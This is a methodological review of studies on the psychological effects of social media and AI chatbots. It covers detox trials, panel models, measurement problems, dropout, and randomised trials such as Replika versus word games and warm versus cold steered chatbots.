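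Researchers also disagree about how long people need to cut down for. *Causal effects of social media use*, a 2025 trial with people who used social media for at least two hours a day, tested a two-week restriction because a recent meta-analysis had found benefits only from restrictions of two weeks or longer. May and colleagues found no clear effect of length. Reducing use appeared to work twice as well as stopping completely, but that difference could also be due to chance. Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) began another meta-analysis of such trials, *Am I Happier Without You?*, because the existing results were mixed.

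Some of the newest studies report large effects but use weaker designs. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that depression symptoms fell by 24.8% and anxiety by 16.1% after young adults spent a week away from social media. This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial. People who join a detox when they feel unusually bad will often feel better a week later anyway, and those who expect to benefit may report that they have.

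The public debate is mainly about teenagers, but researchers have only recently begun to run experiments with them. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* tested whether 82 British pupils would accept three weeks without smartphones or social media. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026*, a report for the British government's technology department (DSIT), describes pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. These pilots relied on qualitative research, which can show how families cope with a limit but can't measure its average effect on mood.

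A much larger trial should help. Yorkshire & Humber ARC, a British health research partnership, planned to start it in Bradford's secondary schools in autumn 2026 with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. An app will limit some pupils' social media use for six weeks. According to *The IRL Trial*, an entry in the public trial register ISRCTN, the main outcome is a 25-item measure of anxiety, and the researchers will randomise groups of pupils instead of individuals. If friends cut down together, the trial can partly test Haidt's idea that the problem is quitting without one's friends. Registering the main outcome beforehand also stops the researchers from choosing among hundreds of analyses later.

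### The warning for AI research

In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Karen Mansfield and colleagues, including Przybylski, based their warning about AI research on 25 reviews of technology and young people's mental health. They grouped the problems into five types: vague research questions, poor measures, narrow samples, designs that can't show cause and effect, and policies that go beyond the evidence. They chose the reviews that had attracted the most attention online, so these were the ones the public and politicians were likely to hear about, but they may not be the best work in the field.

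Two of the meta-analyses that Mansfield and colleagues examined reported that effects became smaller or more consistent as study quality rose. Mansfield and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. This conclusion leaves open whether social media harms some adolescents. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, wrote in 2026 that whether researchers can detect an effect on the whole population and whether social media is safe for teenagers are "related but separate questions".

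Mansfield and colleagues consider self-reported time spent with AI a "perhaps even more concerning" measure than screen time, because AI will be part of so many other products. A teenager may use it in a search engine, a homework app and a companion chatbot on the same afternoon, and a single total would combine all three. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Przybylski warned that "in ten years we could be back to square one". Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to first find out what children do with AI, then run experiments where that is ethical.

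The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigned against harmful social media design, argues instead that "the cast-iron evidence came too late" for social media, after a generation had grown up with products that nobody had properly assessed. Chatbots are spreading faster than social media did, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If researchers need another 15 years to agree on the effects of chatbots, today's children will be adults by then.

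The Center for Humane Technology believes that strong evidence of harm eventually arrived, while Mansfield and colleagues believe that it never did and that several governments acted anyway. South Korea, for example, barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021, and research suggested that the law had no effect. Both groups still want better measures. The Center for Humane Technology complains that teams testing how AI affects people each invent their own constructs and scoring rules, so nobody can compare the results.

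If the harm is real, waiting for conclusive evidence may let it continue. But how much evidence is needed to act early depends on the action. Requiring a chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal teenager has little downside even if such conversations are rare, so it doesn't need evidence of average harm across the population. A ban or a daily time limit takes something away from people who benefit, so it needs stronger evidence. Governments could learn more from such limits by introducing them in some places before others.

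### Where AI research differs

AI researchers have repeated some of the mistakes of social media research. Many rely on people's own reports of their use, and some combine very different things in one measure. Zhang and colleagues' intensity score combines time and attachment, and Folk and Dunn's measure of social use combines advice and companionship. Both teams studied adults, while California's new limits on chatbot sessions are meant to protect children.

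In other ways AI research has started better. Researchers asked early on what people use chatbots for, and some have collected actual conversations. They have also been quicker to run experiments. The earliest week-long social media trial that Allcott and colleagues list dates from 2016, 12 years after Facebook began. OpenAI and MIT published their randomised trial less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

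The comparison with social media has limits, because a chatbot is itself a conversation partner. On Instagram, other people may comfort or hurt a lonely teenager by befriending her, bullying her or posting pictures of parties she missed, whereas on Character.AI the company's product writes the replies. Much of the research on social comparison and online bullying therefore doesn't apply to chatbots, and there are new questions about flattery and about how a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

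AI companions also complicate the measurement of loneliness. Someone who talks to a Replika partner every night may stop agreeing with "I lack companionship" although she sees no more people than before. Social media researchers could assume that companionship meant other people, but researchers studying AI have to ask respondents whether they are including chatbots. Items that mention people, such as "There are people I can talk to", are clearer, though some users may still count the chatbot.

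Haidt's argument about quitting alone probably applies less to chatbots, since a teenager who deletes Character.AI doesn't lose touch with her classmates. Experiments on individuals may therefore capture more of the full effect of chatbots than of social media. But a user who sees the chatbot as a friend could grieve for it, and a short trial of giving it up might measure that grief along with any benefit.

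## Does following the same people over time settle the matter?

A single survey can show whether heavier chatbot users are lonelier, but not why. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, and measured their loneliness with an eight-item UCLA scale. The extended version of the paper, *Chatbot Companionship* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.10 between loneliness and the length of chatbot sessions. That is only just distinguishable from zero and corresponds to about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used chatbots had no detectable link with loneliness.

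Long sessions might make people lonelier, or lonely people might choose longer sessions (reverse causation). Heavier users in the survey also had smaller social networks, but Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether these users had cut back on seeing people or had turned to chatbots because they already had few people to see. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the OpenAI and MIT trial, describes an invented participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. Jonny is much less lonely than before but probably still lonelier than most people. If he also uses the chatbot a lot, a survey taken only at the end would make chatbot use look harmful.

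Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor affects both chatbot use and loneliness. For example, people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, may be lonelier and may also talk to chatbots for longer. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for neuroticism, social network size, problematic chatbot use and several other factors, the link between session length and loneliness fell to 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. But adjusting for problematic use could also hide part of a real effect if long sessions lead to problematic use.

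Liu and colleagues also sorted users into seven profiles. One group (18%) had heavy use and below-average loneliness, and another (14%) had average use and high loneliness. The groups overlapped so much that the profiles are best treated as approximate. The team wondered whether some lonely light users might, over time, come to resemble a group with little trust in other people. Testing this would require surveying the same users again.

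### Two models for repeated surveys

The usual way to analyse repeated surveys is the cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 studies of how two things affect each other over time, more than 90% of which used it. With each score measured from the group average, the model has two equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use + error

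later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness + error

The numbers *a* and *c* show how strongly each January score predicts the same score in May. The cross-lagged slope *b* shows whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier chatbot users were lonelier in May. The slope *d* is used to check for reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to heavier chatbot use.

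A single loneliness score from January is a poor guide to how lonely someone usually is. Suppose Ana and Beth have the same score in January, but Ana uses chatbots far more. If lonely people generally use chatbots more, Ana's heavy use suggests that she is usually lonelier than Beth and happened to be less lonely than usual in January. By May she will probably have returned to her usual level. Her heavy use will then seem to have predicted a rise in loneliness, even if the chatbot had no effect.

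In 2015, Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed a version that separates stable differences between people from changes within a person. This random-intercept model first splits each score into parts:

score = group average + the person's usual level + temporary deviation

It then applies the two equations to the deviations alone. The slope *b* now shows whether someone who uses chatbots more in January than she usually does is lonelier in May than she usually is.

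Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derived an exact formula for the difference between the two models' slopes. The formula can be applied to an invented example in which chatbot use and loneliness have no effect on each other. People's usual levels of the two correlate at 0.5, their temporary deviations from those levels are unrelated, and a fifth of each deviation carries over to the next survey. Usual levels and deviations each have a variance of 1.

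| | True value | Older model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over of loneliness | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Earlier chatbot use and later loneliness | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Earlier loneliness and later chatbot use | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

Ana's case shows where the 0.11 comes from. Suppose her January loneliness is exactly average and her chatbot use is 2 points above average. In this example, people with those scores are usually about 0.27 points lonelier than average, so in January they are 0.27 below their own norm. A fifth of that dip, or 0.05, remains in May, so on average they then score about 0.21 above average. Dividing that by the 2 points of chatbot use gives 0.11. With 1,000 participants, a slope that large would almost always be statistically significant.

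The older model can also give a slope with the wrong sign. If chatbots slightly relieved loneliness in this example, with a true slope of −0.10, the older model would still give +0.05. Usami applied both models to real data from six surveys of 4,671 American adolescents about smoking and their exposure to smoking in films, and the cross-lagged slopes differed in size, statistical significance and sign.

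How much this matters depends on how stable the outcome is. In a study of Tokyo teenagers that Usami describes, stable differences made up about 25% of the variation in depressive symptoms at age 10, compared with 75% for body mass index.

### Objections to both models

The random-intercept model needs at least three surveys. Cao proves that with only two, different combinations of stable differences and temporary changes fit the data equally well, so researchers can't tell which is right, however large the sample. In the review that Usami cites, 39% of the studies had only two surveys. Even with three or more, the model estimates slopes less precisely than the older, simpler model and sometimes produces impossible results, such as negative variances. *To Vary or Not To Vary* (2024) applies the principle that researchers should prefer the older model if it fits about as well.

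The newer model also removes only confounders whose influence stays constant. Someone who loses her job in March may become lonelier and start talking to Replika, and comparing her with her own usual level doesn't remove the effect of the job loss. Researchers can try to measure such changes, but they can't always include them in the model. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, a study of older adults, tried to adjust for circumstances such as health at every survey, but the model failed to reach a solution, so the study used the values from the first survey instead.

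A more basic objection is that the two models estimate different things. If years of chatbot use made someone lonelier before the first survey, the random-intercept model counts that loneliness as part of her usual level and leaves it out of the slope. Methodologists still disagree about which model to use. Lüdtke and Robitzsch defend the older one, if it includes scores from more than one earlier survey, while Lucas has again argued against it. For the claim that chatbots make people lonelier, the random-intercept model seems the better starting point because it compares people with themselves. But if it showed no effect, that would not rule out slow, lasting harm.

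*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* shows why the choice matters for AI. In three surveys analysed with a cross-lagged panel model, students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be slightly less lonely at the next survey. They also tended to be more socially anxious, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The paper describes these results as predictive associations, not causal effects. The first result could arise even if chatbots don't reduce loneliness, because some students may usually feel well supported by everyone, chatbots included.

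Both models also depend on the gap between surveys. If a chatbot's comfort lasts one evening, surveys a year apart will miss it.

### Asking a flawed question again

Repeating a survey can remove errors that stay constant over time. If a man always understates his loneliness by the same amount, the random-intercept model treats the understatement as part of his usual level, so it doesn't affect the slopes. The model handles a constant tendency to agree with statements in the same way. It doesn't remove errors that vary from one round to the next, such as those caused by answering on a bad evening, and Usami warns that these bias its results. A related model estimates this varying error separately, but it needs at least four rounds of the survey and may need about ten to give stable results.

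Repeating a survey question doesn't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. In the follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues' description of companionship use included using chatbots to strengthen social interactions with other people. Someone who rehearses conversations with a chatbot so that she can see her friends more would count as a companionship user no matter how many times the team asked.

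A question's meaning can also change between surveys, especially when companies keep changing the product. Researchers can compare scores over time only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning that it works the same way at each survey. In simple form, a person's answer to an item is:

answer = starting point + sensitivity × construct + error

If an item's starting point shifts, equally lonely or dependent people will answer it differently in different years, and the average will change even though their loneliness or dependence has not. Correlations and slopes also become hard to compare if the item becomes more or less sensitive to differences in loneliness or dependence.

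The chatbot intensity score in the Character.AI study may have had this problem. Between the two surveys, average agreement with "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" fell by 1.19 points on a seven-point scale, while agreement that chatbots were part of everyday activity fell by only 0.38. Users may have become more embarrassed about the app without using it much less, although part of the difference could be because fewer people answered the second survey. The scale's alpha was 0.86 in the first survey and 0.82 in the second, but alpha can't detect such a shift.

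Researchers test for invariance by fitting a model that forces each item's starting point and sensitivity to be equal across surveys, then checking whether the fit gets clearly worse. This can reveal that one item has shifted relative to the others. If all the items have shifted together, the test can't distinguish this from a real change in the construct. The test also requires more than one item, so it can't be used on the single question about emotional isolation behind Folk and Dunn's most worrying result.

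### What the Character.AI follow-up can show

The team's earlier cross-sectional survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, had linked companionship use to lower wellbeing. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbot use at the first survey predicted wellbeing about 12 months later, after adjusting for wellbeing at the start. They split the link into a direct part and an indirect part that ran through chatbot use at the second survey. The table gives both in standard deviations.

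| Chatbot use | Direct link with later wellbeing | Indirect link through use at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, changed question | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Companionship, free text | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 | −0.02 |

None of the direct links was distinguishable from zero. The indirect links were statistically significant, except the one based on the companionship question. That question changed from asking for one main purpose to asking for separate ratings, so it may have understated how much companionship use persisted. The free-text question kept the same wording, so it is a better basis for comparison.

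Each indirect link is the product of two numbers. People whose intensity of chatbot use was one standard deviation higher at the first survey were 0.42 standard deviations higher at the second. At the second survey, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower. The product is about −0.03. Only the first number measures a relationship over time. The second compares chatbot use and wellbeing in the same survey, so reverse causation is possible again. For example, someone whose wellbeing fell after a breakup in March and who then turned to Character.AI in April would contribute to the negative link.

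The study therefore suggests that people who used chatbots more at follow-up than their earlier use predicted also tended to have slightly lower wellbeing than their earlier wellbeing predicted. It doesn't show which change came first. With only two surveys, the team also couldn't use the random-intercept model to separate stable differences between people from changes within them.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem by simulating chatbot use between the surveys. They blended each person's first and second scores in different proportions, sometimes adding random noise. The link with later wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. It would weaken this way if much of the evidence came from comparing chatbot use and wellbeing in the same survey. The simulation also can't show how people's chatbot use actually changed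 between the surveys, because it relies only on the scores from either end.

The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing "through lower human interaction", but the evidence for that pathway is weaker still. Heavier users at follow-up reported less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The team measured in-person time only at the second survey, so the data can't distinguish someone who has always spent her evenings alone from someone who stopped seeing friends after she started using Character.AI.

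### Who comes back

Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 743 did not complete the second. Most had left Prolific, so the team could no longer contact them. About nine in ten of those still on the site took part again, which means few people refused.

The odds of returning for the second survey were about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing and about 37% lower for each standard deviation of higher intensity of chatbot use. The people who returned had therefore been less happy at the outset than the full first sample, and a smaller share of them were heavy users, so the published averages are misleading as a record of change. Average wellbeing was 4.79 for everyone in the first survey and 4.40 for the 439 people in the second. A rough calculation from the odds suggests that dropout could account for more than half of that fall.

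Dropout is less of a problem for the links between chatbot use and wellbeing, because the team adjusted for both as measured in the first survey. It could still bias the results if what happened after that survey affected who dropped out. If people who became absorbed in a chatbot and felt worse also stopped taking surveys, the study would understate the harm. If people who felt better found jobs and left Prolific, the study could overstate or understate the harm, depending on how much they still used chatbots.

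The team again used a Heckman selection model, this time including wellbeing, intensity and the number of Prolific tasks each person had completed. The number of tasks strongly predicted who returned, which helps the model correct for dropout, but the method assumes that this number has no link of its own with later wellbeing. That assumption may not hold, because people who fill in surveys at home all day may also see fewer people, which could affect their wellbeing.

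### Three surveys, but not three measurements

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed people in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. The first two surveys came before and after a five-week experiment, and 114 of the 149 people who completed the experiment answered the third survey. Three surveys are enough for a random-intercept model, but only for variables measured in all three.

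| Measure | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives for using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency of use | Yes | Yes | Different question |
| Loneliness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional use | No | No | Yes |
| Problematic use | No | No | Yes |

People with stronger motives for using AI in August 2024 reported more problematic use a year later (a correlation of 0.55). This held for all four types of motive: escape, social contact, entertainment and getting things done. Suh and colleagues suggest that motives could serve as an early warning sign. They may be right, but some participants could already have had trouble controlling their use in August 2024, when the researchers didn't ask about it. Motives were also fairly stable from year to year, so strong motives and problematic use may simply be lasting traits of the same people.

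Emotional use accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. Suh and colleagues interpret this as a risk from "drift" towards emotional use, but they acknowledge that they would need repeated measurements to show any drift. Their measure of emotional use has only two items, using AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties", and someone who needs help with a spreadsheet could agree with the second. The problematic use scale also includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is itself emotional use. The team removed that item in one check and tested each emotional item separately in another, and the link through emotional use remained both times. Overlapping questions therefore don't explain the whole result, but the study still can't show whether people drift towards emotional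 use over time.

Loneliness in June 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), but loneliness in August 2025, measured in the same survey as problematic use, correlated with it at 0.29. Problematic use may have made people lonelier, or people who felt low on the day of that survey may have answered both sets of questions more negatively. The 0.03 correlation gives little support to the idea that lonely people go on to develop problematic use, but with 114 participants it can't rule out a modest link.

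Dropout probably made serious problems harder to find. People who completed the last survey were older and less impulsive than those who dropped out, and fewer of them had reported a mental health condition at the start (47% versus 74%). Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale.

The team did measure AI dependence every time, and the average rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. Over the same 14 months, both positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened. People may have become more dependent, or the same answers may have come to mean something different as AI became a more ordinary part of life. Suh and colleagues say they can't separate changes in the AI systems from changes in the people using them.

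## Do randomised trials escape the problem?

Random assignment deals with the confounding that repeated surveys can only reduce. If researchers toss a coin to decide who talks to a chatbot for a month, both groups will contain about the same share of people who are anxious, newly divorced or short of friends. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody thought to measure, and habits of answering, such as always understating one's loneliness.

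At the end, though, the researchers still compare questionnaire scores, and a difference between the groups has three parts:

difference in scores = effect on loneliness + effect on how people answer + chance

A larger sample shrinks the third part, but neither it nor random assignment removes the second. For example, Replika users may count the chatbot as company when they answer, while Wordle players have no chatbot to count. The size of the first part depends on what the comparison group does and when the researchers ask.

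### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). People in the personal and non-personal groups got a new prompt each day.

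The trial had four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight-item UCLA scale (ULS-8) | Lonely feelings and judgements about relationships |
| Socialising with people | Six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | How many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and can ask for help |
| Emotional dependence | "Craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), reworded for chatbots | Longing for the chatbot |
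| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | Absorption, lost control and harm |

The second scale is poorly suited to a four-week trial. Respondents report how many people they see or hear from at least once a month, so a woman who cancels half her dinners with the same four friends could get the same score as before.

The team published more than one version of the paper, and their main results differ. In the March 2025 version, voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any outcome. Both versions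 describe the same 981 people, so the difference presumably comes from the analysis.

One reason to prefer the later result is that the main models in the March version adjusted for how many minutes people used the chatbot. The random assignment could have affected those minutes, so adjusting for them can undo the balance that the assignment created.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in each group are lonely (a score of 3), half are not (a score of 2), and the chatbot changes nobody's score. With text, only the lonely people chat for ten minutes a day. Voice is more fun, so everyone who has it chats for ten minutes a day. Among ten-minute users, average loneliness is 3 for text and 2.5 for voice, so voice appears to reduce loneliness. It isn't clear that this happened in the trial, but an analysis that doesn't adjust for minutes of use avoids the risk.

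The trial's most often repeated finding is that longer use went with worse outcomes. In the later version, people who voluntarily used the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. But because participants chose this extra use themselves, the trial has the same difficulties on this question as an ordinary longitudinal study. Lonely participants, for example, may have used the chatbot more because they had more free evenings. The associations were also small. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports coefficients of up to about 0.06. To learn what longer use does, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, such as five or forty minutes a day.

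The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell very slightly across all the groups, but they might have fallen without a chatbot too. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 finished. If unhappy people abandoned one version of the chatbot more often than another, the remaining groups were less alike than the ones the researchers created.

### Replika against word games

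*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University, included a group without a chatbot. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle and Connections. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and took part on an average of 6.6 days a week. The 155 who finished (78 with Replika, 77 with word games) answered the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

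Neither loneliness nor social health, an 18-item score covering friendships, belonging and leisure, differed significantly between the groups at any point. This trial is better evidence about companion chatbots than the OpenAI and MIT trial, but its estimates are imprecise because each group had fewer than 80 people. A simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, several times the effect of leaving Facebook described earlier.

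The two groups did differ on a three-item measure of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now". On day 7, the Replika group averaged 1.95 out of 5 and the word-game group 1.46, with a similar gap on day 14. By day 21, the groups no longer differed significantly. The result is hard to interpret, because wanting company could mean that the chatbot left people unsatisfied or that it made them more sociable. The researchers also compared the groups on five scores over three weeks, which made it more likely that a gap would appear by chance.

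### Measured change and perceived change

Guingrich and Graziano also asked people to rate how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family or friends, from 1 ("very harmful") to 7 ("very helpful"). The average ratings did not differ significantly between the Replika and word-game groups, but within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects.

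To measure change, researchers ask "How often do you feel left out?" on day 1 and day 21, then compare how the answers changed in the two groups. The participant only has to describe her life as it is, and researchers use the comparison group to estimate what would have happened without Replika. If they ask her to judge the change herself, she has to estimate what her last three weeks would have been like without it. People tend to base such estimates on their own theory of what should have happened, as with the skills course described earlier.

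The link between humanlike perceptions and reported effects is weak evidence of real effects, because people rated both the chatbot's mind and its influence in the same surveys, and an enthusiast would give high ratings on each. The word games also suggest this, since people who credited them with more humanlike qualities, such as feelings or consciousness, tended to report larger effects on their social lives (a correlation of 0.33, against 0.52 for Replika). In addition, nobody randomly assigned how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

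The headline score also doesn't show whether the effect was good or bad. It measures how far each answer is from the neutral 4, so a person who calls Replika slightly helpful for her social interactions (5) and slightly harmful for her family relationships (3) scores 1, although her answers average out to neutral. The paper's abstract calls the result a possible "cause for concern". But when Guingrich and Graziano took direction into account, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more *positive* effects, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.71.

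The researchers tested the same idea with the social health scale and found no significant link. That test deserves less weight because it compared how humanlike people found the chatbot with their average social health, not with how much their social health had changed.

Measured change is also a poor guide to how individuals have changed. Suppose a loneliness scale has a reliability of 0.9 and people's scores correlate at 0.8 between the first day and the last. If each score has a variance of 1, the variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, and random error contributes 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, or half of it. The average change for a group can still be accurate, but a researcher who picks out the ten people whose loneliness scores fell most will partly be selecting people whose scores fell by chance.

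A trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish shows how measured results can differ from participants' comments. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), participants reported higher resilience, but the trial found no effects on depression, anxiety or stress. When the researchers asked "What was it like using the Flourish app?", 58% of people spontaneously described better overall wellbeing. The paper treats these comments as support for the measured results. The comments do show that people liked the app, but the comparison group couldn't be asked the same question because they never had the app.

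### Guessing what the researchers want

The Flourish researchers say they can't rule out that demand characteristics produced some of the benefits. In a drug trial, the comparison group can take a dummy pill so that nobody knows who got the real one, but there is no dummy chatbot. People who talk to a "supportive" AI every day and then answer questions about their wellbeing can easily guess what the study is about, and some will want to help the researchers by reporting benefits.

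Even slight shading of answers can matter, because the effects in this field are small. If 30% of a chatbot group guess that the researchers hope for an improvement, and each of them raises their answers by 0.2 standard deviations, the group's average rises by 0.06 standard deviations. People who have read that chatbots are bad for them might instead report feeling worse.

Demand is also a concern when people give something up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports benefits from going without AI, but participants in such a study know that they have stopped using it. Its count of face-to-face contacts is probably less open to wishful answers than its loneliness score, because people would have to report meetings that didn't happen to inflate the count.

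Guingrich and Graziano reduced the problem by giving the comparison group a task with a similar feel, in an app with similar rewards. Both groups also talked to a researcher about their social lives on the first and last days and answered the same questions about loneliness, so any effect of that attention should be similar in both. The comparison task wasn't perfectly disguised, because the surveys asked people whether word games can feel love, fear and hunger.

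### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

Researchers can go further by giving every participant a chatbot and changing only its behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that used five versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model behave more warmly when added to its internal calculations and more coldly when subtracted. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a continuing relationship, while the coldest was formal and did none of these things.

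In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates, and to use a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. People in every group were using a chatbot and answering the same questions about it, so they had little reason to suspect that the comparison was about warmth. About 91% of those who started the trial completed it.

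The team measured loneliness with eight UCLA items, social connection with the Lubben scale, depression and anxiety with four items (PHQ-GAD-4), and general wellbeing with five (WHO-5). They combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. After four weeks, people with warm versions did not differ from people with cold versions on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10).

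These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects of warmth, which the Replika trial could not do. But the loneliness items were split between the emotional and social scores, so a change in loneliness alone would be diluted in both.

People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06, −0.11 to −0.01). Because the researchers assigned the topics, confounding is unlikely to explain the difference. The wording of the questions could still contribute to it, because someone who has spent a month talking about her worries may notice them more, and may report more symptoms on a depression questionnaire without being more depressed.

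To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or just helped less than political ones, Kirk and colleagues compared these people with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after one conversation (0.01), and somewhat better after a month of political ones (0.09). The paper's interval for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

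This comparison was not randomised, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. The daily users also answered the final questions in the same session as their last conversation, while the others had not talked to the study's AI for weeks. The paper concludes that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" to psychosocial health. Random assignment supports that conclusion for the AI's warmth, but not for using AI at all.

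Attachment changed more than wellbeing did. Each Friday, people rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" on a scale from 0 to 100. People with warm versions of the AI scored about 6 points higher than people with cold ones. Across all versions, sadness rose by about 2 points a week, but Kirk and colleagues note that the last week drove the rise. The statement referred to a weekend break in the first three weeks and to the end of the study in the fourth, so the rise is weaker evidence of growing attachment than the gap between warm and cold versions is.

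To check the self-reports, the team let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9), which is good evidence that the sadness item measures something real. But on average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

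Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking for the AI fell. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because sadness rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. In the more informative randomised comparison, about one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one.

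The institute's researchers have also studied personal advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that after 20-minute conversations with AI, people reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. A trial needs a wellbeing measure and a comparison group to show whether such advice also makes people happier.

A question about following advice can also favour one group. One of the reliance items in the trial by Kirk and colleagues asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice or used its information that week. People who had talked about emotional topics scored higher on reliance than those who had talked about politics, and the gap grew over the month. This item may have contributed to the gap, because it is much easier to act on a suggestion about sleep than on an argument about tax policy.

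### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness as well as a person does?

Two sets of experiments appear to contradict each other. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness more than other common technologies did, and as much as interacting with a person (summarised in Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*). Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, found that a chatbot did no better than a diary and a person did better than both.

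Li and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, each student either chatted every day with a chatbot called "Sam" that was designed to be a caring friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. They answered the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on day 15. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

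According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 2% among students who talked to Sam, and by the same amount among those who kept a journal. Without the journal group, the researchers might have credited Sam with a small improvement that came from settling in at university or from answering the questions a second time.

Timing probably explains much of the conflict over whether chatbots help. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness around single sessions and over a week of daily use, while Li and colleagues measured it after two weeks. Suppose each conversation makes someone less lonely for two hours. She will report relief every day if asked straight after the conversation, but may report none if asked on day 15 how often she feels left out. The wording of the items matters too, since people answering the UCLA scale rate how often they have a feeling, while a rating made after a chat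 can reflect the chat.

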